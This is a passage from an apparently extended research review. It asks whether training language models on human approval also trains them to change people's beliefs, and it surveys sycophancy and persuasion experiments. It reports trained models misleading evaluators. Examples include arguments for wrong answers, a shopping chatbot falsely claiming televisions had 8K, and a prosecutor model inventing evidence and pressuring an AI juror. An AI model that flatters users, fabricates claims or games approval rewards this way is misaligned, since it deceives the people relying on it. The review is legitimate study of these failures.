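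Two AI responses may also contradict each other, whereas an agency's draft adverts nearly always argue for the same conclusion. A rater who already believes one of two contradictory responses has a reason to choose it, but that reason wouldn't help them choose between two adverts against smoking. Raters' labels could follow their beliefs either more closely or less closely than ratings of adverts do, depending on how much weight raters give to correctness.

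## Chatbot experiments that measured both approval and belief

Researchers can measure approval and belief in the same experiment by randomly assigning each participant to one version of a chatbot, then asking what they think about the subject and about the chatbot. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly to study sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts warrant.

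### Telling people they were in the right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either affirmed what the poster had done or disapproved of it.

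In the remaining experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up to either affirm or disapprove. The affirming version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on scales from 1 to 7, after affirmation than after disapproval.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author also varied (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
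|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues gives a total of 1,604 people because it lacks the experiment in the middle column.

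People's ratings of whether they were in the right measure belief, since they can hold that view of their own conduct more or less firmly. Willingness to make amends is an intention, and the other four ratings measure approval. The real conflicts are better evidence about belief than the imagined disputes, because people in the imagined disputes answered from somebody else's point of view.

Affirmation raised both approval and belief. With real conflicts, it raised belief more than approval. The published confidence intervals imply that it raised people's conviction by about 0.6 standard deviations and their rating of the reply's quality by about 0.3.

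Affirmation can raise both averages without the same people reacting in both ways. Suppose it makes half of all participants two points surer that they were right, and makes half of them rate the reply one point higher. The averages will rise by 1 point and 0.5 points, close to the results for real conflicts, whether the two halves contain the same people or entirely different ones. A high rating would be a good sign that someone had become surer if the halves were the same, but a sign that they hadn't if the halves were entirely different.

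It also doesn't show that people liked the reply because it had convinced them. They may have already thought they were right and liked the reply for agreeing with them, just as raters in some preference datasets tend to favour agreeable responses.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because people often took supposedly neutral replies as affirming. It is therefore also unclear how much of the difference of about one point came from affirmation making people surer and how much from disapproval making them less sure. If most of it came from disapproval, the experiment would mainly have shown that a critical reply can change someone's mind and get a lower rating for it.

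### Changing the stated author

The experiment in the middle column also varied who participants thought had written the reply. Half believed a person had written it and half believed an AI system had, although an AI system wrote every reply. In this factorial design, every combination of the two features gets its own group, so researchers can estimate the effect of each feature separately and find out whether one changes the effect of the other.

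Participants rated the same replies 0.64 points higher for quality when they thought a person rather than an AI had written them. They also trusted the adviser's ability more, by 0.56 points, and its integrity more, by 1.09 points. But the stated author had no significant effect on how far participants thought they were in the right, or on their willingness to make amends. An affirming reply swayed them about as much even when they trusted its supposed author less.

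Presenting the adviser as human raised approval with no detectable change in belief. Someone who saw only the ratings might have expected this adviser to be more persuasive.

Participants' impressions of the adviser were linked to belief in one respect, as affirmation had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. Cheng and colleagues didn't assign that impression at random, though, and people who already sided with the person in the dispute may have found it easier to see an affirming reply as objective.

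The experiment in the left-hand column also varied tone, with half of the replies warm and informal and half neutral and machine-like. Warmth made no significant difference to belief, rated quality or the likelihood of returning. Its one significant effect was on trust in the adviser's integrity. Affirmation increased that trust, but the increase was 0.57 points smaller when the replies were warm.

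Sun and Wang (2025) independently varied a chatbot's sycophancy and friendliness in an experiment with 224 people. When the chatbot was already friendly, sycophancy made it seem less authentic, and people trusted it less. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that participants' attitudes to self-driving vehicles, the subject of the conversations, stayed much the same.

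### Facts, validation and enjoyment

The stated author could affect approval without affecting belief because it was separate from the content of the reply. The effects of agreement are harder to separate, because a chatbot that agrees with someone about gun control usually both validates them and gives facts that support their side. Either could affect what they think of the chatbot or of gun control.

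*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants in total. The last experiment separated approval from belief. Hedrih (2026) describes the design of all three in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

The earliest experiment had 1,083 participants in the United States, most of whom talked about gun control with GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to validate the views of one group and question those of another, and it had no special instructions for a third. A control group talked with it about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after the conversation.

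*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made people's views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made views 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make views significantly more extreme.

The next experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Rathje and colleagues report that disagreeable chatbots lowered both extremity and certainty across all three topics combined. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the same work more cautiously, saying the instructed chatbots "sometimes" shifted attitudes. In a separate study, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 American adults chat about polarised topics and concluded that chatbots can be powerful tools for making individuals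 less polarised.

Across the three experiments, people preferred the validating chatbots, chose them over the disagreeable ones, and considered the disagreeable ones highly biased. The argument from persuasiveness requires that an AI system that can change someone's belief can win their approval by doing so. In these experiments, the chatbots that drew people away from their own positions were less popular. However, the changes in belief were small, and an AI system built to win approval could move people further in the direction they already favoured.

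The final experiment, with 1,183 people and three AI models, crossed agreement with facts. Some validating chatbots gave facts that supported the user's view, while others only validated. Some disagreeable chatbots gave opposing facts, while others only disagreed. An invented example shows how such a design can separate two causes. Suppose users start out 70% sure that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and each talks with one of four chatbots:

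| Chatbot | Average belief afterwards | Average enjoyment (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees and gives supporting facts | 77% | 5.5 |
| Disagrees and gives opposing facts | 63% | 4.0 |
| Agrees without facts | 71% | 5.5 |
| Disagrees without facts | 70% | 4.0 |

When the chatbots give facts, users of the agreeing one end up 14 points more certain than users of the disagreeing one. Without facts, the gap is only one point. Users enjoy the agreeing chatbot 1.5 points more in both cases. Agreement therefore increases enjoyment with or without facts, but it has little effect on belief unless the chatbot also gives facts. If the researcher had tested only the two chatbots that give facts, agreement would have seemed to increase both enjoyment and certainty by itself.

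Rathje and colleagues found that when the chatbots provided facts, people who talked with the validating one ended up with more extreme views than those who talked with the disagreeable one. Iyer reports no difference between the two groups when the chatbots provided no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts made people's views more extreme and more certain, while validation made people enjoy the conversation more.

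Finding a gap between one pair of groups but not the other isn't enough to show that facts matter, because the two results could differ only by chance. The difference between the gaps (13 points of belief in the invented example) needs its own test. Comparing the validating and disagreeable chatbots also can't show whether the validating one made views more extreme or the disagreeable one made them less extreme.

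A chatbot's tone may still affect belief to some extent. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a policy that many people know little about. The experiment independently varied whether the information favored or opposed the policy and whether the tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the information had a strong effect on attitudes, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect.

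These results suggest that a model trained only on people's enjoyment would learn to validate them, which by itself may change their views very little. But approval includes more than enjoyment. People in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues also considered the validating chatbots unbiased, even though some of those chatbots gave facts supporting only one side. A rater who cares about fairness could sincerely give such a chatbot a high score and also come away with firmer views.

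### A persona that people liked less

Disagreement also lowered approval in an experiment where the chatbot was not instructed to change anyone's mind. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Before and after each discussion, participants rated their agreement with the proposal and their confidence in that opinion on five-point scales. The team analysed 597 discussions.

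Each participant talked with one of four personas, all based on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini:

- The objective persona had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, point out errors, and hold its position unless the user gave it a reason to change.
- The soft-sycophantic persona began with agreement and raised concerns gently.
- The hard-sycophantic persona had instructions never to tell users they were wrong.
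- The baseline persona had no added instructions.

People liked the objective persona least. Adjusted for topic and initial views, its ratings on five-point scales were 0.78 points below the baseline's for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Its respect and satisfaction ratings were also lower than those of either sycophantic persona.

However, opinions changed about as often whichever persona people talked with. The table gives the share of discussions with each result. Naveed and Fain count an opinion as stronger if it moved away from the neutral midpoint. The third column is all changes minus those cases.

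| Persona | Opinion changed | Became stronger | Changed without becoming stronger | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 36.1% | 19.0% | 17.1% | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 37.7% | 28.3% | 9.4% | 3.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.7% | 7.0% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 38.9% | 26.4% | 12.5% | 9.7% |

The experiment detected no difference between the personas in opinion change, but this does not show that they had the same effect on belief even though they differed in approval. With about 150 discussions per persona, the difference between two of these percentages is uncertain by roughly 11 points either way. The objective persona's true rate of opinion change could therefore be anywhere from about 12 points below the baseline's to about nine points above it.

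Counting changes also doesn't show their direction. If one persona made a third of people surer of their opinions and another made a third doubt theirs, the two would have the same score. Something like this may have happened here, because changes after talking with the objective persona were less often towards a stronger opinion. People who talked with it also moved an average of 0.36 points further towards disagreement with the proposals than people who talked with the baseline. Naveed and Fain point out that this needn't mean people moved away from their original views, since some opposed the proposals from the start.

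The difference in confidence is in the same direction but is based on few cases. If the discussions were divided evenly among the personas, confidence fell in about 21 discussions with the objective persona and five with the baseline. The odds of a fall were about five times higher with the objective persona, with a plausible range of 2 to 14 times. The overall test across all four personas narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the team corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Average confidence rose slightly, by amounts that did not differ significantly between personas.

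The experiment gives good evidence that the objective persona received less approval, and some evidence that it affected opinions differently. It doesn't show that approval can fall while the effect on belief stays the same.

The reason for the lower approval is also uncertain, because the personas differed in tone as well as agreement. The objective persona had instructions to skip unnecessary praise, while the sycophantic ones had instructions to be warm. Cheng and colleagues found that warmth had little effect on rated quality, so contradiction is the more likely reason, but their participants were judging advice about personal disputes and the finding may not apply here.

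Naveed and Fain call their result an accuracy-approval gap because the objective persona was also the most accurate in a separate test. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer to factual questions, the objective persona ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the hard-sycophantic persona. But the participants never saw those questions. They discussed proposals with no agreed right answer, so their ratings don't establish whether they would prefer a less accurate answer to a more accurate one. Naveed and Fain acknowledge this and say their results do not mean that people knowingly preferred incorrect answers.

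### When more agreement stops winning approval

Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust, although the hard-sycophantic one should have earned the best ratings if people simply liked agreement. The baseline was already agreeable. In one benchmark, where 50% would be neutral, it took the user's side 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective persona and 89.5% for the hard-sycophantic one.

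A larger experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann found the same limit. They gave 1,510 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either went straight to their decision, talked with an ordinary chatbot, or talked with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

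Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether a chatbot entrenched people by measuring the gap between the final choices of those who had leaned in opposite directions. They expressed this gap in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chatbot.

| Condition | Gap between the two sides |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 1.00 |

Talking with the ordinary chatbot brought the two sides closer, even though most of the points it raised supported the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the chatbot to drive the two sides apart. The more sycophantic version left people about where they would have been without a chatbot.

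It also received slightly less approval. Participants rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary version. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot in a later task, although that difference could be due to chance. Their choice had a small probability of taking effect, so they had a reason to answer honestly. Changing the underlying model mattered more. People were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o.

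Conlon and Schwardmann measured beliefs as well as choices by asking participants how confident they were that the best decision lay on the side they had leaned towards. The ordinary chatbot had no significant effect on the gap in that confidence between the two sides. There is therefore stronger evidence that it changed people's choices than that it changed their beliefs.

Cheng and colleagues found that agreement raised approval and strengthened people's views. Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra agreement kept people closer to their initial leanings but slightly lowered approval. The results probably differ because Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. Approval may rise with agreement until a chatbot is about as agreeable as ordinary ones are now, and then level off.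 Beyond that point, more agreement could still affect people's decisions without raising approval.

### From ratings to choices

In the main comparisons by Cheng and colleagues and by Naveed and Fain, each participant rated only one kind of chatbot. These ratings are more like a thumbs-up for a single response than a preference label, and their averages can't be converted into the share of people who would choose one reply over the other.

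With real conflicts, affirmation raised the average quality rating by 0.46 points. If every participant would have rated the affirming chatbot about half a point higher, it would win every direct comparison. But if 40% would have rated it 2.5 points higher and the other 60% would have rated it 0.9 points lower, the average difference would still be 0.46 points, and the affirming chatbot would lose 60% of the comparisons. Ratings from participants who saw only one version can't show which case is closer to the truth.

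Seeing two replies together could also change how people judge them. Someone who reads only an affirming reply may not notice that it leaves out the other person's side of the argument. Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, and that participants often described the chatbots that gave them as fair or honest. Showing a critical reply beside the affirming one would make the omission easier to spot, but it might also make the affirming reply look kinder, so the label could shift in either direction.

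Comparing two replies would also change the effect on belief. A rater who reads both sees arguments for and against, which may partly cancel out, as they could for the knuckle rater. An experiment that gives each person only one side will probably find a larger change in belief than labelling would produce.

Who gives the rating also matters. In the experiment with real conflicts, participants rated a chatbot that had just told them whether they had behaved well. A paid rater judging a reply to a stranger has less reason to want the stranger to be in the right, so an affirming reply might get less approval from the rater and affect the rater's beliefs less.

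Finally, approval may outlast belief, because a rating used as a training label stays in the data even if the rater's change of mind wears off. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment that measured 1,982 people's political attitudes and their satisfaction with a political discussion with a chatbot. By the second wave of questions, only one of the reported effects on attitudes was still detectable.

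## Training on one outcome and testing the other

Telling a chatbot to agree with people specifies the behaviour, whereas training it to win their approval may teach it any habit that raises its approval score. To find out whether a model trained for approval also gets better at changing beliefs, or whether one trained to change beliefs also wins more approval, researchers have to train it on one outcome and measure the other. Few have done so, and the best-known attempt had a serious flaw.

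### Wrong answers that more people accepted

In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model that is small by current standards, to answer questions about long passages. For each question, the model had to choose one of two possible answers and argue for it.

One version learned from a reward model trained on 38,716 Chatbot Arena comparisons. These are ordinary preference labels, so training rewarded approval. The team then hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers from before and after training. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per answer.

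The readers rated their confidence that the model's answer was correct, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25. The paper counts any rating above 50% as "human approval", although the ratings measure perceived correctness.

The team also tried a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. In a programming task, the team rewarded a second small model for passing the two easiest tests, and ten students judged its programs.

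| What training rewarded | Rise in "human approval" | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The evaluators kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training and writing slightly more tests for the later programs.

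The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. When a question has two options, it chose the same wrong answer both times. The readers were therefore judging two arguments for the same false conclusion, and far more of them accepted it after reading the trained model's argument. This is fairly close to a persuasion experiment, but no group read the passage without an argument, so we can't tell whether the original arguments persuaded anyone, only that the later ones were more convincing.

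Training changed the model's arguments. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and its invented evidence could be irrelevant. Afterwards, it defended one answer throughout and invented better evidence. One reader accepted a made-up economic case because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

Wen and colleagues also ran a comparison in which training rewarded the model only for giving the right answer to the question or writing a program that passed every test. Correctness improved, but "human approval" rose only slightly or even fell, so a model can evidently become more accurate without people believing it more. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs also rose much less than in the main runs. Training had not rewarded the model for explaining itself well, so its explanations on the passages were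 poor, and many readers answered that they were unsure.

### What happened when the passages were restored

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a problem they found in this experiment's code while trying to build on it. During training, the model received only the start of each passage, fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the full passages averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as missing information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, with none of the passage.

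The model could therefore do little more than guess, and the reward model could not distinguish correct guesses from wrong ones. In Chandna and colleagues' re-run of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time. Since training could not improve accuracy, it could only improve how good the argument sounded.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and rewrote the prompts. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training. To isolate the effect of the passages, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again. Accuracy stayed not far above chance, although it no longer fell as the reward increased. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but the change of model or prompts also mattered.

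These results undermine the 2024 study as evidence about ordinary training, but they don't show that the repaired training would be harmless, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human readers. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it was wrong. Their reward model also had more to go on than a visitor to Chatbot Arena would normally check. It was prompted to judge whether the answer was correct, and the prompt marked which quotations really appeared in the passage.

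They re-ran only the version with Chatbot Arena preferences. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. This fault is milder and may explain less of the result.

In correspondence, the original team defended the limits as realistic, since people judging long texts can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentions these limits. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but they dispute how strong that incentive is in standard training.

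The study is still informative about cases where people's preferences supply the reward but the reward can't depend on the truth. Training then makes false answers more believable, much as the theory by Lang and colleagues would predict for raters who see only part of what happened. When the reward model received the passage, correct answers could earn reward for being correct. Whether training on approval misleads people therefore depends heavily on what the judge can check.

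### Satisfied customers who bought the wrong television

Another experiment let the judge learn more later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to advise shoppers. The chatbot had a table of prices and features for three products, which the customer couldn't see and had to ask about. A larger AI model played the customer, decided what to buy, and compared pairs of conversations to supply the preference labels.

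The team also scored how well each purchase turned out. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked what the customer needed scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product was $400 scored 0.8.

When the customer compared conversations without knowing how the purchase had turned out, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the purchase score fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the trained chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had it, when none did.

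A customer who buys a television for a feature it lacks has presumably come to believe that it has that feature. The argument from persuasiveness depends on this connection, in which a false claim changes a belief and the belief produces approval. The connection arose here because the customer cared about a fact that only the chatbot could supply, which isn't the case for someone asking for a birthday poem.

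The approval also depended on the simulated customer still holding the belief when it made the comparison. When Liang and colleagues asked for the comparison only after showing the customer how the purchase had turned out, training raised both satisfaction and the purchase score. That outcome could itself be simulated, as long as the chatbot's sales talk couldn't influence it.

The labels came from an AI model acting as a customer, and the team inferred this simulated customer's beliefs from its purchases. But the team also tested the finished chatbots with real people, who made better purchases and were more satisfied when they used the chatbots trained on outcomes.

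*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the wording of responses. After training on feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, but in a shopping test the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. Counts of such language describe the text, so they are weaker evidence about belief than the purchases are.

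### Choosing the reply most likely to change a mind

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used belief change itself as the reward. The team trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change someone's view, using 56,283 conversations in which people had stated their views before and after. During new conversations, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method, called best-of-N sampling, uses a reward model to select replies without changing the model that writes them.

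This method increased persuasion by 2.32 points with two open Llama models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With models that large companies had already post-trained, the average gain was only 0.63 points. That gain was indistinguishable from zero in one experiment and 0.80 points in another that used 20 drafts instead of 12.

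A rough formula helps to explain the difference. If the effects of the drafts follow a bell curve, the expected gain from each reply is

$$\text{gain} = \rho \times \sigma \times m_N$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects on belief, and $\rho$ is the correlation between those effects and the reward model's scores. $m_N$ is how many standard deviations the best of $N$ drafts typically lies above the average, which is 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20. If $\sigma$ were half a point and $\rho$ were 0.4, choosing from 12 drafts would add about a third of a point per reply.

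Going from 12 drafts to 20 increases the gain by only 15%, but halving $\sigma$ halves it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a small $\sigma$ limited the method with the companies' models, whose drafts may have been so alike that choosing among them made little difference.

### More persuasive and less accurate

The reward model did not account for whether a claim was true. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the chatbots' claims and found that the changes that increased persuasion mostly reduced accuracy.

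| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models: select replies for belief change | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama models: imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o: March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Instructions had a similar effect. Of eight strategies, telling models to use facts and evidence made them the most persuasive. But under that instruction, only 62% of the claims by the March version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the others.

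The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the team told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive than when it was told to use real information. Across all conditions, the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion once the team controlled for the total number of claims.

More likely, people respond to the quantity of information, and a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong. Selecting replies for belief change added about one checkable claim per conversation with the Llama models. The conversations the team expected to be most persuasive averaged 22 such claims, of which nearly 30% were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was about six claims, of which 16% were inaccurate.

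The third row of the table doesn't show that learning from people's preferences is why the newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive, even though the two versions are thought to be the same size and to differ only in their post-training.

But preference labels are only one part of post-training, and OpenAI could have changed other parts between August and March. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the companies' post-training as unobservable. The newer version might have learned to give more facts because raters liked detailed answers, or because OpenAI added detailed examples. To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, identical except that only one learned from preferences, and compare how each affects people's beliefs.

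### The algorithm doesn't know why an answer won

In an experiment from October 2026, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues used a preference algorithm with data on changes in people's agreement instead of their preferences (*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*). They started with arguments for various claims and people's ratings of their agreement with each claim before and after reading. They scored each argument by subtracting the rating before reading from the rating after. They then paired arguments for the same claim whose scores differed by more than two points, and labelled the higher-scoring one the winner.

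An algorithm called Identity Preference Optimization trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs. It doesn't need a separate reward model. For a winning text $y_w$ and a losing text $y_l$, it compares the probability that the model gives each text now, $\pi$, with the probability before this stage, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

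$$\text{loss} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

At the start of this stage, $h$ is zero. Training reduces the loss by making the winner more probable relative to the loser, until $h$ reaches the target $1/(2\tau)$. A larger $\tau$ lowers the target, which keeps the model closer to where it began.

The formula doesn't depend on how the winner was chosen. In the example of the two leaflets on knuckle cracking, readers rated A more highly, but B lowered their belief in the myth further. If the label records ratings, A is $y_w$ and the model learns to write like A. The same algorithm trains the model to write like B if the label records belief change, because B is then $y_w$. A developer therefore can't tell from the term "preference optimization" whether a model was trained on people's preferences.

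In a 2024 comparison, Wen and colleagues trained with the same reinforcement learning method but two different rewards. A score learned from preferences led to more convincing errors, while rewarding true correctness led to more right answers.

Dalmiere and colleagues tested their models on 835 people in the United States, who read texts on ten political issues and rated their agreement before and after each one. Each person read texts from a single source.

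| Source of the texts | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Model before persuasion training | 0.103 |
| After supervised training on arguments | 0.178 |
| After preference optimization as well | 0.185 |

Supervised training, in which the model learned to imitate the arguments, increased the change by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization added 0.03, which could easily be chance. With about 175 people in each group, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.24, so a useful gain is still possible. The team says its result doesn't establish that the two models are equally persuasive.

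Surprisingly, supervised training was the stage that worked, though it didn't use belief change. The team hadn't filtered the arguments for it by their effect, so the model learned from weak and strong ones alike. Only the preference pairs contained information about who had changed their mind, and they came from the same dataset, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

The scores were also crude. They were measured without a control group, so they included ordinary drift in people's views, and if different people read the two arguments, the winner might have won only because its reader was more receptive. The experiment shows that developers can use belief change as input to a preference algorithm, but it provides much less evidence about how well that works. The team hadn't registered its plan in advance, and GPT-4's failure to beat a neutral text is hard to reconcile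 with larger studies, in which similar models clearly changed people's views.

### Training against a simulated listener

Belief change is expensive to measure in people, so several teams use an AI model as the listener. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning made even small models much more persuasive in simulated settings. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) probes the simulated listener's belief during the conversation, so that training can reward progress as well as the final result.

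Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, looked at what else such training teaches. Their models played the prosecutor in historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, with a fixed list of evidence, and tried to convince an AI juror over three turns. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction:

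$$\text{reward} = \mu_3 - \mu_0$$

where $\mu_0$ is the probability at the start and $\mu_3$ the probability after the third turn. With a stubborn juror who began at 10%, the smaller model gained 49 points before training and 86 afterwards, which left the juror about 96% in favour of conviction. The number of invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six.

The tactics most strongly associated with a larger change in the juror's belief included inventing evidence, misrepresenting it and pressing the juror to "update your belief", as well as some legitimate ones, such as logical argument. The reward didn't distinguish between the two kinds. Adding a penalty for dishonest and coercive tactics cut their number by more than half, but also made the gain in persuasion much smaller. Models trained to recognise invented evidence did so almost perfectly, but still used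 about as many dishonest and coercive tactics as before.

The courtroom result conflicts with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that people weren't more persuaded by a model told to make things up. An AI juror may be more easily persuaded by fabrication than a person is. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* found that AI models given only a prompt were poor stand-ins for people whose beliefs change during a conversation. The models scored 64 for resemblance to humans, compared with 80 for the human reference. The courtroom result is good evidence that rewarding belief change alone can encourage fabrication, but not that fabrication would persuade a human jury.

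Persuasion training doesn't always damage accuracy. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly revised AI models' debating instructions, selecting them either for persuading or for being right. In most conditions, the instructions selected for persuasion held up better on new questions. In one small test, the most persuasive strategies were also usually the most accurate. In a debate, an opponent can attack a bad argument, which probably makes bad arguments less rewarding, whereas the AI juror heard only from the prosecutor.

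### The missing test

None of these experiments shows whether people would prefer a model trained to change beliefs. The most direct test would be to train a model on belief change and have preference raters compare its responses with those of the original model, but no published study appears to have done this.

Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to such a test by randomly assigning people to chatbots with and without the belief-change reward model, then asking everyone to rate the conversation. They don't report in the main text of their preprint whether the reward model changed those ratings. Even if they did, the ratings wouldn't show which of two replies people would choose.

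A simple version of the test would need no further training. Researchers could take the reply that the belief-change reward model picks from 12 drafts, set it beside a reply drawn at random, and ask raters which is better without telling them how either was chosen. The result would depend on how the reward model's scores correlate with approval across replies to the same message. If both follow a bell curve and raters always choose the reply they approve of more, the selected reply would win as follows:

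| Correlation between belief-change score and approval | How often the selected reply wins |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 64% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.3 | 36% |

O'Keefe found that ratings of adverts barely predicted which advert worked better, which is some evidence for the middle row. But those raters were judging persuasiveness. People judging helpfulness might rate a persuasive reply higher for its extra facts or lower for being one-sided.

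Replies selected for belief change tend to contain more claims, so raters might prefer them for their detail without believing any of it. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing replies of similar length with similar numbers of claims. They could also measure belief change among some of the raters, as persuasion experiments do. If the selected replies won only among raters whose beliefs they had changed, that would suggest persuasion was producing the approval. Some other feature of the replies would be a more likely cause if they won equally often among raters who remained unconvinced.

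The choice of questions would also matter. In the political experiments, the chatbot had a position to defend, so a rater who wanted balanced information could reasonably dislike every draft. Ordinary requests for information would be closer to the work preference raters do. The reward model would have to predict how far each reply moved people towards whatever it asserted, since there would be no assigned position to measure against.

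## What the reward signals in current use respond to

Training experiments usually reward one outcome at a time, but companies combine several rewards and publish only an outline of the mixture. OpenAI explained in May 2025 that the choice of signals and their weights shape how a model behaves. The considerations it lists don't include whether an answer changed anyone's mind. Whether users believe an answer can still affect training through the signals that companies do use.

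### What could raise each score

People still compare responses. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks. Users also rate responses, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025) describes using their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to train the company's models.

AI systems also judge responses. Anthropic said in January 2026 that Claude ranks possible responses using its constitution, a long document about how the company wants its models to behave. Those rankings can help train later versions of Claude. For some tasks, software can check the work by running a program's tests or verifying a proof.

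| Signal | Could approval raise the score? | Could adoption raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Yes, directly | Yes, if a response convinces the rater and the rater cares which answer is right |
| Users' thumbs | Yes, directly | Yes, if a response convinces the user and they like it for that reason |
| AI rankings against written principles | Only indirectly, if the AI judge has learned people's tastes | No, because no person reads the response |
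| Tests and proof checks | No | No |

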